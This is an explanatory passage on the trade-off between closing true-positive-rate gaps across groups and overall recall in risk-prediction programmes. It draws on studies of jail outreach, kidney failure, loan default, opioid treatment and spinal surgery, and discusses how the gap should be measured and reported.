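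They also tried a method that limits the gap during training. When they took the 500 people with the highest scores from the resulting model, the gap was no smaller than on a list from an ordinary model. The method had limited the gap only at its own threshold, and a list of 500 required a much higher one.

Goethals and colleagues found the same weakness in three widely used fairness methods on the Adult data. As they changed the share of people selected, the difference in selection rates between men and women varied widely. A developer who trains with a penalty but selects a fixed number of people therefore has to measure the gap among the people selected. Setting each group's number of places after training is more dependable than expecting the right λ to still work for that selection.

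### Outreach to people leaving jail

The Johnson County model later went into a field trial. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme in which a crisis team could contact 100 people a month. In the last year of test data, 82 of the 100 people with the highest scores returned to jail within a year.

The researchers restate the result on fairness at the top of the list from the earlier study of the same county, so their paper doesn't add another programme with a negligible loss.

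The researchers plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate in each group as the threshold fell. The curves for white, Black and Hispanic people were similar near the top of the risk scores, but the model did noticeably worse for Black people in the middle and lower ranges. A larger programme would select people from those ranges, which a short list mostly avoids, so closing its gap in true positive rates would probably lose more detections.

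The trial gave the county a reason to keep the list short, because outreach had its clearest effects on the people at highest risk. Their use of the county's mental health services rose by 11 percentage points from 16%. They also spent about 12 fewer days in jail on average, though that difference could be due to chance. The trial selected people by risk alone, so it didn't test whether a list that equalised recall would bring the same benefits.

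### How far the small losses generalise

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani present the programmes they studied as counterexamples to the belief that fairness always greatly reduces accuracy. The programmes do refute that belief, but they don't show that the loss is usually small. A single research team studied them all, and every programme offered help and had far fewer places than people who needed one.

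The researchers suggest that the loss from equalising recall was small because the lists were short. When a programme selects only people at high risk, many true cases lie just above and just below the threshold, so a small shift in each group's threshold equalises recall. They expect larger losses in programmes with more places, where thresholds would have to move further, and in programmes whose data predict much better for one group than for another.

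Goethals and colleagues only partly agree. In their data, the loss at very low capacity was negligible only when the base rate was much higher than the share of people selected and the model was good enough. The El Salvador programme meets the base-rate condition, since it selected about 3% of pupils and 25% dropped out. But the two-group example with 20 places selects 1% of people when 10% are cases, and it still loses a fifth of its detections. The riskiest people have a 60% risk in A and a 40% risk in B, so replacing someone from A with someone from B loses 0.2 detections on average, however short the list is.

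In the real programmes, the people who lost places must have had similar risk to those who gained them. If closing the gap in Johnson County moved 100 of the 500 places, for example, a loss of less than one point of precision would mean fewer than five lost detections. The people who lost places would then have been, on average, less than five percentage points riskier than those who gained them. A developer can check this before changing anything by comparing the scores of people who would leave the list with the scores of those who would join it. The check is reliable only if the scores are calibrated in both groups.

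### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Some of the gap may come from an arbitrary choice of model. Suppose two groups have 100 true cases each, and two models fill the same number of places. The first model finds 75 cases in group A and 45 in group B, and the second finds 62 and 58. Both find 120 cases, so they have the same overall recall and precision, but the gap in true positive rates is 30 points for the first model and 4 points for the second. Researchers use the term "model multiplicity" for cases where many models are nearly equally accurate.

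Such models differ mainly in how they rank people whose outcomes are hard to predict. If one person in group A and one in group B each have a risk of about 25%, ranking either one higher barely changes the expected number of cases found. Hundreds of such choices can change the gap in true positive rates considerably while hardly affecting the total.

In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) studied all the models whose accuracy is within a set tolerance of the best possible. They found that the fairest of these models is much fairer than one picked at random, so a developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find it. The number of models to choose from also grows quickly as the tolerance increases. With a large dataset, though, the average model in the set tends to be as inaccurate as the tolerance allows.

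This analysis probably overstates how much choice developers have. Dai and colleagues count every possible set of yes-or-no answers as a model, including many that no training method would produce. They also measure fairness by demographic parity and a balance of error rates, and they don't fix the number of people flagged. They cite work by Laufer and colleagues, who found that searching for the fairest model can be computationally very hard and that the results may not hold up on new data.

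In the Johnson County study, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani trained a wide range of models. Every one had a significant gap before they adjusted it, so relying on multiplicity alone, by choosing the fairest model, would still have left a significant gap. Separate thresholds narrowed the gap far more, and they also depend on the near-ties that make multiplicity possible.

### What it takes to avoid the loss

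If a programme can add places, it can close the gap without finding fewer cases in total. Goethals and colleagues observe that adding places is often politically easier than asking the better-served group to accept less.

In the two-group example, keeping recall at 65% overall and equal in both groups means finding 65 cases in each. In A, the 100 people at 60% risk include 60 cases, and about 17 people at 30% risk include the other five. In B, the 100 people at 40% risk include 40 cases, and 125 people at 20% risk include the other 25. The programme therefore needs about 342 places instead of 300, or 14% more. It still finds 130 cases, so false alarms rise from 170 to 212.

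The number of places needed to find one more case depends on the risk of the people who would be added next. Starting from the equal list of 300, raising both groups' true positive rates by one percentage point takes 3.3 more places in A and five in B, and finds two more cases. If everyone left in B had a risk of only 3%, the same increase would take more than 36 places in total.

Los Angeles considered increasing the City Attorney's Office's places from 150 to 218, the number needed to bring every racial and ethnic group's recall as close as possible to that of the best-served group. This would also have increased total detections. Returning to 109 detections would have taken only about 154 places, if the extra places yielded detections at the same rate as the rest of the equal list.

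Some people lose places they would have had before, even when the total number of cases found stays the same. With 342 places in the two-group example, the programme finds 25 more cases in B and 25 fewer in A, where the true positive rate falls from 90% to 65%. Closing the gap without lowering A's rate takes 850 places.

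## What happens in experiments when the penalty weight is raised?

In recent experiments, penalising the gap in true positive rates has sometimes left overall recall almost unchanged and sometimes lost more than a quarter of the cases that an ordinary model found. Both outcomes occurred in one study of kidney disease. Unlike the programmes with fixed places, most of these experiments let the number of people flagged vary, so recall may rise simply because the model flags more people.

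### Kidney failure

Nakamoto and colleagues used records from 2017 and 2018 to predict which kidney patients would progress to end-stage disease in 2019. To choose the penalty weights, they tried ten values of α, from 0.1 to 0.99. Higher values favour a smaller gap over accuracy. They also tried three ways of combining the gaps between white patients and the other three groups.

| Gap used to choose the model | α | Overall recall | Accuracy | Gap, Black patients (points) | Gap, Hispanic non-white patients | Gap, Asian patients |
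|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 38% | 95% | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| Average weighted by group size | 0.1 to 0.99 | 39% | 95% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Widest gap | 0.1 | 27% | 95% | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Widest gap | 0.2 to 0.3 | 32% | 95% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Widest gap | 0.4 to 0.99 | 31% | 90% | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The third way, an average that counts every group equally, led to the model with 32% recall when α was 0.6 or less and to the model with 31% recall when α was higher.

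When the gaps are averaged by group size, the results support the researchers' conclusion that the penalty made the model fairer without an appreciable loss of fit. Recall rose by one percentage point, so the model identified about 28 more of the 2,817 patients who progressed. The average gap fell by 85%, mainly because the gaps for the two larger groups closed. But Asian patients, who make up only 12% of the three groups combined, were still ten points behind.

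Choosing the model by the widest gap narrowed the Asian gap much further but missed many more cases. The model with 27% recall found about 310 fewer patients than the model without a penalty. No group was more than four points behind white patients, so the TPR for white patients must have been about 28%, some ten points lower than before. The TPR for Black patients must have been about 24%, also well below its earlier level. Only about 100 Asian patients in the study progressed, and the model probably found no more than seven extra cases among them. Most of the narrowing was therefore levelling down, which the 95% accuracy figure did not reflect.

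Raising α didn't reliably narrow the targeted gap. When the researchers selected models by the widest gap, moving α from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the selected model's widest gap from four points to six and lowered its accuracy by five points. Chance probably explains this. They scored candidate models on one fifth of the data at a time, and each fifth contained only about 20 Asian patients who progressed, so a single patient could change the TPR for Asian patients by five points.

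The gains for Black and Hispanic non-white patients are also uncertain. In the study's breakdown by group, the unpenalised model has TPRs of 38% for Black patients and 40% for Hispanic non-white patients, no lower than the rate for white patients. By those figures, only Asian patients had a lower TPR than white patients. However, the study's comparison of methods starts from gaps of six and eight points for the other two groups.

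Nakamoto and colleagues also tried the constrained method of Agarwal and colleagues. With an allowed violation of 0.1, it closed all three gaps but found only 14% of cases. With an allowed violation of 0.01, it found 4%. A version that searches over a grid of weights found 83% of cases, but its accuracy was 40%, so it flagged more than 60% of all patients, and Asian patients were still 17 points behind. The comparison may be unfair to the constrained method, because the penalised models flagged anyone with a risk above 15%, a threshold suited to finding cases, whereas the constrained method normally treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

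### Simulations that measured accuracy

The same researchers tested their penalty on simulated populations of a million people with three overlapping groups, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. They report accuracy, which can fall because of false alarms as well as missed cases, so these results don't show what happened to recall.

When the groups each made up between 20% and 37% of the population, setting α to 0.5 narrowed the average gap by eight points and lowered accuracy by three. When each group made up only 2% or 3%, the gap narrowed by seven points and accuracy also fell by seven. Helping such small groups changed many decisions because the models didn't have group membership as an input, so they could raise a small group's scores only by raising the scores of everyone with similar characteristics.

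A third simulation had one group with 1% of the population and two much larger ones. Choosing models by the widest gap instead of the size-weighted average narrowed the widest gap by seven points and lowered accuracy by four points. The same choice also had a large effect in the kidney data. In the other two simulations, where the groups were similar in size, the three ways of combining gaps gave similar results.

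In each simulation, the gap fell sharply over some range of α while accuracy fell only modestly. When the researchers left out one of the nine predictors, the models were generally less accurate at any given gap. Results also varied more between repetitions when the groups were small, so a developer with small groups can't rely on getting the average result.

### Loan defaults

In their loan study, Song and colleagues varied the penalty weight λ, and the TPR gap between borrowers under 25 and everyone else closed and then reversed. They measured performance by cost-sensitive risk, which here is 0.8 times the share of borrowers who are missed defaulters plus 0.2 times the share who are false alarms. They conclude that a well-chosen penalty can greatly reduce the gap while maintaining performance.

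Cost-sensitive risk can stay the same while recall falls. With these weights, it doesn't change if the model misses 100 more defaulters but raises 400 fewer false alarms. The result shows that the penalty did little harm by the lender's measure of error, but it doesn't show how many defaulters the model found at each λ.

The group sizes also made a small loss likely. Under-25s were 1.4% of borrowers and 2.2% of defaulters, or roughly 220 of 10,000 defaulters. Raising their TPR by 12.7 points, the size of the original gap, would find about 28 more defaulters and add 0.3 points to overall recall. A model could do this without affecting many other borrowers. If the two groups had been about the same size, closing the same gap would have required changing the predictions for far more borrowers.

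For the same reason, overall recall is a poor indicator that λ is too high. At λ = 2, the gap had reversed and was 48.9 points wide. If only the under-25s' TPR had changed, a developer watching overall recall alone would have seen it rise by about 1.3 points.

The choice of error weights affected recall much more than closing this gap could have. Before adding any fairness penalty, Song and colleagues trained a model with equal weights on missed defaulters and false alarms, and it missed every defaulter. Weighting a missed defaulter four times as heavily as a false alarm raised recall to 36%, and they used that weighting for the rest of the experiment.

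They also varied λ in two simulations. Each simulation fixed a target weight, 0.6 in one and 0.3 in the other, and measured how far a model fell short of the best result for that target. The curves therefore don't show what is lost by narrowing the gap. The shortfall was smallest when training used the target weight, as their theory predicts.

### Opioid treatment

In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without a fairness adjustment. They used records of 366,825 US outpatient treatment episodes in which patients received medication for opioid addiction. One set of models predicted which patients would drop out early, so that clinics could offer them reminders, counselling or help with transport. Patients dropped out early in about 54% of episodes.

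They tried reweighing, Agarwal and colleagues' constraint, and separate thresholds for each group. Reweighing changes how much each training record counts, so that group and outcome are no longer associated in the weighted data. The table gives their results for boosted decision trees, their most accurate type of model. The overall figures are averages of their rates for each group, weighted by the group's number of cases or non-cases.

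| Adjustment | TPR, white patients | TPR, Black patients | Gap (points) | Overall recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 78.6% | 23.0 | 59.6% | 33.8% |
| Reweighing | 59.5% | 60.6% | 1.1 | 59.7% | 34.2% |
| Constraint | 74.9% | 76.3% | 1.4 | 75.1% | 50.5% |
| Group thresholds | 62.2% | 61.7% | 0.6 | 62.1% | 37.2% |

Reweighing nearly closed a 23-point gap in TPR with no loss of overall recall and almost no increase in false alarms. The share of dropouts the model identified fell by 18 points among Black patients and rose by four points among white patients. Overall recall did not fall because white patients accounted for 82% of dropouts.

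With the fairness constraint, the model flagged 64% of patients instead of 48%, which raised recall by more than 15 points. For every 1,000 episodes, it found about 84 more dropouts and raised about 77 more false alarms. An ordinary model with a lower threshold would also have found more dropouts, so the increase isn't evidence that the constraint improved the model.

This wide gap was easy to close because the models couldn't separate patients very well. Their AUC was 0.69, where 0.5 is no better than chance, and many patients probably had scores close to the threshold. Black patients dropped out somewhat more often than white patients (60% against 53%), and a modest difference in scores was enough to put many more Black patients above the threshold. Removing that difference swapped patients with similar risks across the threshold. Reweighing therefore changed the training data only slightly,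 giving each record a weight between 0.90 and 1.15. The models also ranked patients about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of 0.69 for white patients and 0.67 for Black patients.

Leaving race out of the boosted trees' predictors reduced the gap in false positive rates from 27 points to 16 and lowered the AUC by only 0.001. A gap remained because other predictors are correlated with race.

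### The same adjustment in different models

Wang and colleagues trained a second set of models to predict who would stay in treatment for more than 180 days. Here a true case is a patient with a good outcome, so recall is the share of patients who stayed that long whom the model identifies. Several adjustments left the false positive rate almost unchanged, so their effect on recall is easier to see.

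Before any adjustment, the boosted trees identified 29.4% of white long-stayers and 52.9% of Black ones, and overall recall was 33.5%. Reweighing narrowed the gap from 23.5 points to 7.9, with recall at 33.2%. The constraint narrowed it to 0.8 points, with recall at 32.9%. The false positive rate was 13.7% in all three cases. The constraint therefore closed almost the whole gap while reducing the number of long-stayers identified by about 2%. Group thresholds also closed the gap, but they raised recall to 62.4% and the false positive rate to about 37%.

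The gaps between age groups were even wider, and the loss from closing them depended heavily on the type of model.

| Model | TPR, ages 18–24 | TPR, ages 25–54 | TPR, 55 and over | Overall recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 11.1% | 23.6% | 67.3% | 28.4% | 13.0% |
| – with constraint | 20.0% | 20.9% | 18.9% | 20.5% | 11.2% |
| Random forest | 21.1% | 27.2% | 63.9% | 31.6% | 13.2% |
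| – with constraint | 29.8% | 31.6% | 32.3% | 31.6% | 13.8% |
| Boosted trees | 22.3% | 28.9% | 67.2% | 33.5% | 13.7% |
| – with constraint | 30.4% | 31.5% | 31.2% | 31.4% | 13.1% |

In the random forest, the constraint cut the widest gap from 43 points to less than three without lowering overall recall, though the false positive rate rose slightly. In the boosted trees, recall fell by about two points. In logistic regression, it fell by almost eight points, so the model lost more than a quarter of the cases it had identified. The oldest patients' TPR dropped sharply in every model, but in logistic regression the TPR also fell for the middle group, which contains more than three-quarters of all long-stayers.

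Part of the loss in logistic regression came from flagging fewer people, as the lower false positive rate shows. The constrained version was also unstable. When Wang and colleagues repeated each experiment on ten random splits of the data, the group TPRs in this model had a standard deviation of about seven points, compared with about one point or less in the other two. A developer who tested only one kind of model could easily mistake the loss in that model for the general effect of closing the gap.

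Group thresholds worked badly with the fourth type of model, a small neural network, where the gap between the oldest and youngest patients fell only from 48 points to 45. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's scores were bunched near 0 and 1, in which case changing a threshold would affect few people.

### Spinal surgery

A model can also narrow gaps without a penalty on them. Yuan, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Fairness-Aware Task Decomposition to Improve Equity in Post-Spinal Fusion Complication Prediction*, divided patients into clusters by age and sex. They trained one neural network with a shared core and a separate final part for each cluster, and gave patients in smaller clusters more weight. The λ in their formula only discourages large parameter values, a standard precaution against overfitting, so raising it would not put more weight on fairness.

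The data covered 2,059 patients who had spinal fusion surgery for scoliosis, and the models predicted whether each would have zero, one, two, or at least three complications. The clustered neural network had higher recall than an ordinary one (73% against 71%) but lower accuracy (75% against 77%) and a lower AUC (0.86 against 0.89). The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, because the test set had only about 420 patients.

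The recall figure probably averages the rates for all four outcomes, including no complications, so it probably isn't the share of complications that the model found. Yuan and colleagues don't report TPRs for each group, and their fairness measure, the equalized odds difference, covers both true and false positive rates. This difference fell from 44.4 to 14.8 points for age and from 13.8 to 9.4 points for sex.

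The accuracy figures for each group suggest levelling down.

| Group | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, clustered network |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 0–18 | 79.1% | 75.0% |
| Ages 19–35 | 85.0% | 76.5% |
| Ages 36–50 | 75.4% | 74.2% |
| Ages 51 and over | 76.3% | 74.4% |
| Women | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Men | 83.2% | 74.5% |

The range in accuracy across age groups shrank from about ten points to less than three, but accuracy fell in every age group. It rose slightly for women and fell by much more for men. These are changes in accuracy rather than recall, and some could be noise, but they don't suggest that the clustered network works better for every group.

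Yuan and colleagues then removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. Without the extra weight for smaller clusters, the age difference widened from 14.8 to 39.7 points, while the sex difference narrowed from 9.4 to 5.4. A weight that narrows one gap can therefore widen another, which a developer who checks only one characteristic would miss.

The reported results were better on a second dataset, from South Korea, where the task was to predict death after surgery. Recall rose from 77% to 79%, accuracy rose from 87% to 90%, and the equalized odds difference for age fell from 19.5 points to 5.4. However, the ordinary network's reported accuracy was 81.8% for men and 87.6% for women, and the data had more than five men for every woman, so its overall accuracy should have been about 83%, not 87%. This inconsistency makes the reported improvement hard to rely on.

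### Where the losses are small and where they are large

The kidney and opioid studies give enough detail to compare how much recall fell in each experiment for every ten-point reduction in the widest gap.

| Experiment | Widest gap (points) | Overall recall | Recall lost per ten points of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid treatment, race, boosted trees with constraint | 23.5 to 0.8 | 33.5% to 32.9% | 0.3 |
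| Opioid treatment, age, boosted trees with constraint | 45.0 to 1.1 | 33.5% to 31.4% | 0.5 |
| Opioid treatment, age, logistic regression with constraint | 56.2 to 2.0 | 28.4% to 20.5% | 1.5 |
| Kidney failure, widest gap, α = 0.2 or 0.3 | 15 to 4 | 38% to 32% | 5.5 |
| Kidney failure, widest gap, α = 0.1 | 15 to 4 | 38% to 27% | 10 |

The opioid figures are for predicting who stays in treatment. Recall fell much less there even though the gaps were wider, so the size of the original gap is a poor predictor of how much recall is lost in closing it.

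One difference between the opioid and kidney data is whether the small group had the higher or lower TPR. In the opioid data, patients aged 55 and over had the higher TPR and made up only 14% of the long-stayers. Lowering their TPR in the boosted trees reduced overall recall by about 4.9 points, but higher TPRs among younger patients added back 2.8. In the kidney data, Asian patients had the lower TPR and made up only about 4% of cases, so even a large improvement for them would add little to overall recall, while any fall in the TPR for everyone else would reduce it a lot.

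The kidney model also couldn't directly adjust scores for the group that was behind, because it didn't use race as a predictor. The opioid models used race and age as predictors, so they could adjust each group's scores more directly. This fits the theory that closing a gap reduces recall more when a model must infer group membership. It can't be the whole explanation, because the kidney model chosen by the size-weighted average didn't use race either and lost no recall, though it left most of the Asian gap in place.

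The results for race in the opioid study are also consistent with the idea that the first reductions in the gap sacrifice the least recall. Reweighing narrowed the gap by about 16 points and lowered recall by 0.4 points. The constraint narrowed the gap by seven more points and lowered recall by another 0.3, which is nearly twice as much recall lost per point of gap. The evidence is weak because it compares two different methods and such small differences could be due to chance.

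Only the loan study raised λ far enough on real data to show the gap reversing. To find the weight at which this happens, a developer has to train models at several weights and measure the gap at each, recording which group has the higher true positive rate.

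## How should the trade-off be measured and reported?

The gap in TPR alone doesn't show how many true cases a programme misses. In the two-group example, the gap is zero whenever both groups have the same TPR, but the programme misses 120 of the 200 true cases at a TPR of 40%, 80 at 60% and 20 at 90%.

### What to report

Readers need each group's TPR and number of missed cases, and the overall recall, precision and number of places, before and after the adjustment. They also need results at several penalty weights, because one weight gives only one point on the trade-off curve. The table below covers the two-group example with risks that vary smoothly around the threshold. The programme has 300 places throughout, and the penalty weight λ is the number of detections it would give up to shrink the gap by 100 percentage points.

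| λ | TPR in A | TPR in B | Gap, A minus B (points) | Missed in A | Missed in B | Overall recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 40% | +50 | 10 | 60 | 65.0% | 43.3% |
| 8 | 85% | 45% | +40 | 15 | 55 | 64.8% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 76% | 51% | +25 | 24 | 49 | 63.8% | 42.5% |
| 40 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 40 | 40 | 60.0% | 40.0% |

A health board that thinks closing the gap completely would mean missing too many people might accept λ = 20, which halves the gap and misses two or three more people in total. If the developer reported only the top and bottom rows, the board wouldn't know this choice existed.

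These results should come from people whose data the developer didn't use to choose the weight. If a developer tries 20 weights and keeps the one with the smallest gap on a validation sample, that gap is small partly by luck and will be larger in new data. Sharma and colleagues take this precaution even when estimating the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve at each size of gap. They set the thresholds on one part of the data and estimate the error rate and the gap on another. Their estimate also gives developers a benchmark, since a model that makes far more errors than the minimum for its gap could probably be trained better. The error rate combines missed cases and false alarms, so a developer who cares specifically about missed cases would need a similar curve for recall.

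*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* gives a fuller report, comparing racial and ethnic groups on calibration, AUC, false positive and false negative rates, and the shares of flagged and unflagged patients whom the model classified correctly. The researchers calculated the error rates at a 5% risk threshold and explained that they set it low because missing a recurrence was the main concern. About three-quarters of patients had predicted risks above that threshold, so the results don't show how the models would perform in a clinic that could follow up only a tenth of its patients.

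*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) argues that developers should document the choices behind any group-by-group evaluation, because some of them affect the results. For a gap in true positive rates, these choices include which groups to compare, who counts as a true case, and how many people the model may flag.

### Comparing models at the same capacity

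The gap can change a great deal with the number of places in the programme, even when the model stays the same. With the original two-group scores and a single threshold, the gap is 60 points with 100 places, 50 points with 300, 10 points with 500, and zero with 850.

To isolate the effect of a penalty, a developer has to compare the old and new models with the same number of people flagged. Suppose the old model flags 300 people and the new one flags 500, while the gap falls from 50 points to 10 and recall rises from 65% to 85%. If the old model would have had the same gap and recall when flagging 500 people, the improvement comes from flagging more people, not from the penalty. When policy fixes the risk threshold rather than the number of people flagged, the developer can also report how the old model performs with its threshold lowered to flag as many people as the new one.

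Even when two models flag the same number of people, which one looks fairer can depend on whether we compare the groups' true positive rates by their difference or their ratio. Suppose two models each flag 300 people, and each group has 100 true cases.

| | TPR in A | TPR in B | Difference (points) | B's TPR ÷ A's TPR | B's miss rate ÷ A's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 45% | 15 | 0.75 | 1.38 |
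| Model 2 | 30% | 20% | 10 | 0.67 | 1.14 |

Model 2 has the smaller difference in TPR between groups and a ratio of miss rates closer to 1, while Model 1 has a ratio of TPRs closer to 1. Model 1 also finds more cases in both groups, which cannot be seen from any of the three comparisons.

Fixed limits on the gap have the same weakness. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, notes that several widely used fairness toolkits calculate ratios between groups, and that some give 80% to 125% as the required range. That range comes from American disparate-impact law, which concerns practices such as hiring. Drukker, Armato and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity*, treated a TPR difference of more than ten points as a sign of bias. A very short list can easily pass that test even if nobody in one group gets help. With ten places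 in the two-group example, all ten go to people in A, so the TPR is 6% in A and zero in B, a difference of only six points.

### Which group is ahead

A reported gap also needs a sign to show which group has the higher value. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models to predict which people in American census data earn more than $50,000 a year. They limited the difference between men's and women's average scores (a demographic parity requirement) and tightened the limit in steps. They also trained the models to withstand small deliberate changes to people's records. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the models tested on records changed in this way.

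| Model | Allowed difference in average score (points) | Difference in selection rates (points) | TPR gap, men minus women (points) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 15.8 | 15.4 | +9.8 | 70.7% |
| Logistic regression | 12.2 | 9.2 | −2.7 | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression | 7.1 | 0.3 | −19.9 | 59.0% |
| Neural network | 15.8 | 14.8 | +1.8 | 73.1% |
| Neural network | 12.2 | 9.6 | −9.8 | 71.1% |
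| Neural network | 7.1 | 2.9 | −22.5 | 67.0% |

The TPR gap reversed in both models. By the tightest limit, the models were missing a much larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women. A larger share of men than of women in the data earn over $50,000, so flagging equal shares of each gives women more flags per high earner. If Rivas and Frank had reported only the size of the gap, the logistic regression's results would have been 9.8, 2.7 and 19.9, and readers could not have seen that the group with the lower TPR had changed.

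If men start ahead, the gap reverses when women's TPR rises relative to men's by more than the initial gap. In logistic regression on unaltered records, men started 17.3 points ahead. The middle limit lowered men's TPR by 15.8 points and raised women's by 4.5, a relative change of 20.3 points, which put women three points ahead. More than three-quarters of that change came from finding fewer of the high-earning men. The selection rate fell by 8.4 points for men and rose by only 1.0 for women, so the model also flagged fewer people overall, which may explain some of the drop in men's TPR.

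Rivas and Frank prove that equal selection rates are compatible with any TPR gap. In their extreme case, half of each group are true cases. The classifier flags all the true cases and nobody else in one group, and flags everyone except the true cases in the other. It therefore flags half of each group, but the TPR is 100% in the first and zero in the second.

Their study limited selection rates rather than the TPR gap, but penalizing the TPR gap can also overshoot, as it did for the young borrowers. It is hard to find exactly where the gap reverses because, near zero, the logistic regression's gap had a standard deviation of about five points across the three runs, which was larger than the average gap. Only 18 of the 24 individual sequences of results crossed zero.

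### How much of a gap is chance

Suppose a test sample contains 50 true cases from a small group and the model flags 30 of them, so the estimated TPR is 60%. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), which here is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or 6.9 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, about 14 points, so the group's real TPR could plausibly be from 46% to 74%.

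The margin of error for a true positive rate depends on the number of true cases in the sample. At a base rate of 10%, a sample of about 500 people contains 50 cases. Cutting the margin to five percentage points would take about 370 cases, or 3,700 people.

A large comparison group barely reduces the uncertainty in the gap. If its TPR is 70% and the sample has 800 of its cases, that rate has a margin of only about three points. Combining this with the small group's 14-point margin gives √(14² + 3²), or about 14 points, for the gap. If the estimated gap is 10 points, the true gap could be as large as 24 points, or the small group could be four points ahead.

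The effect of a penalty is easier to measure than the gap, because the developer can test both models on the same people. Suppose a group has 50 cases, and the penalised model flags six that the old model missed but misses one that the old model flagged. The group's TPR rises by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. If the developer treated the two tests as separate samples, the margin would be about 19 points. Reporting how many cases each model found that the other missed lets readers calculate the smaller margin.

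Drukker and colleagues estimated their margins of error by bootstrapping: they redrew the sample at random many times and recalculated the gap each time. They tested nine models that grade lung damage in chest X-rays of 814 COVID-19 patients, of whom 279 had moderate or severe damage. In the worst case, a model's TPR for patients under 30 was 26 points below its TPR for those aged 50 to 64, with an interval from 9 to 48 points. The model that won the competition on overall agreement with radiologists had TPR gaps of more than ten points for three of the 12 groups compared, while the runner-up had no gaps that large.

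Bootstrapping can make a result look too certain when the model finds every case in a small group. One model's TPR was 11 points higher for Asian patients than for white patients, with an interval of only 7 to 15 points. The sample had just 31 Asian patients, and perhaps ten of them had moderate or severe damage. The narrow interval suggests that the model found all of these cases, because every redrawn sample would then give a TPR of 100% for Asian patients. Finding ten out of ten is compatible with a real TPR as low as 69%.

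A fixed limit such as ten points also produces many false alarms about bias. With 50 true cases in a small group and no real gap, chance alone would put the estimated gap above ten points about one time in six. A developer who checks 12 such groups should expect about two to exceed the limit. Drukker and colleagues left out two groups that had two and three patients respectively. This avoids meaningless estimates but leaves the models' performance for those groups unknown.

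Sampling error is particularly harmful when a developer uses a small group to tune the penalty. In the smooth version of the two-group example, suppose the validation sample understates group B's TPR by 14 points. A developer who moves places from group A to group B until the measured gap is zero will move too many and leave A 14 points behind. The programme then finds about 108 cases instead of the 120 it would find with no gap, because the extra swaps replace people at 60% risk with people at 5% risk. If the sample instead overstates B's TPR by 14 points, the developer stops with B still 14 points behind, and the programme finds about 125 cases.

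The kidney study compared penalty weights on samples with only about 20 Asian true cases. A TPR of 19% measured on 20 patients has a margin of error of about 17 points, which is larger than the 15-point gap the researchers were trying to close. Developers whose data include small groups can repeat the search on different splits of the data and check whether the resulting weights are similar. If they aren't, developers can combine several years of records or set a maximum weight in advance.

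### When a gap reflects different risks

A model can treat people with the same risk alike and still have a TPR gap. Suppose the programme in the two-group example enrols another 2,000 people in group A, each with a risk of 1%. They include 20 true cases, all below the 25% threshold. With no change to the model, group A's TPR drops from 90% (90 of 100 cases) to 75% (90 of 120).

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. In their view, a fair decision-maker holds everyone to the same standard by using the same risk threshold for every group. Error rates also depend on people whose risks are far from the threshold, so a difference in error rates may reflect the groups' risks more than how the model treats them.

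Corbett-Davies and Goel's evidence comes from false positive rates in the COMPAS data from Broward County. About 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. The predictions were about equally good for the two groups, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75, but the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They could equalise the rates either by discarding information about Black defendants until the AUC for that group fell to 0.57, or by using thresholds of 17% for one group and 31% for the other instead of 25% for both. In a longer paper with the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that constraints on group disparities typically lead to policies that are worse than some alternative on every objective.

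Camp proved that a TPR gap is unavoidable when base rates differ and two common conditions hold. First, people with the same score have the same chance of being a true case in both groups, and this chance rises with the score. Second, the higher the score, the more common it is in one group relative to the other, which is called a monotone likelihood ratio. For example, one group might have half as many people as the other with a score of 20%, equally many at 40%, and twice as many at 60%. Under these conditions, the group with the higher base rate has a higher TPR and a higher false positive rate at every threshold that flags some people but not everybody.

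The result also sets a minimum size for the differences. If the base rates are 20% and 10%, either the lower-risk group's miss rate is at least twice the other group's, or the higher-risk group's false positive rate is at least 1.125 times the other's (90% ÷ 80%). The COMPAS scores approximately meet both conditions. The two-group example doesn't, because its groups have equal base rates and its gap comes from a difference in information. Camp warns against using the theorem to calculate an "expected" gap or as an excuse not to check how a model performs for each group.

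In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use causal diagrams to show that whether to expect a gap depends on how the groups differ. Suppose smoking and age raise the risk of a disease in the same way in two groups, but one group is older and smokes more. The best model is calibrated in both groups, but its TPRs will generally differ. Now suppose the model works from symptoms, and the disease causes the same symptoms in both groups but is more common in one. Any model that ignores group membership will have the same TPR in both groups, so a gap would be a sign that symptoms differ or that something is wrong with the data. Adding group membership to the predictors could improve the predictions and open a gap.

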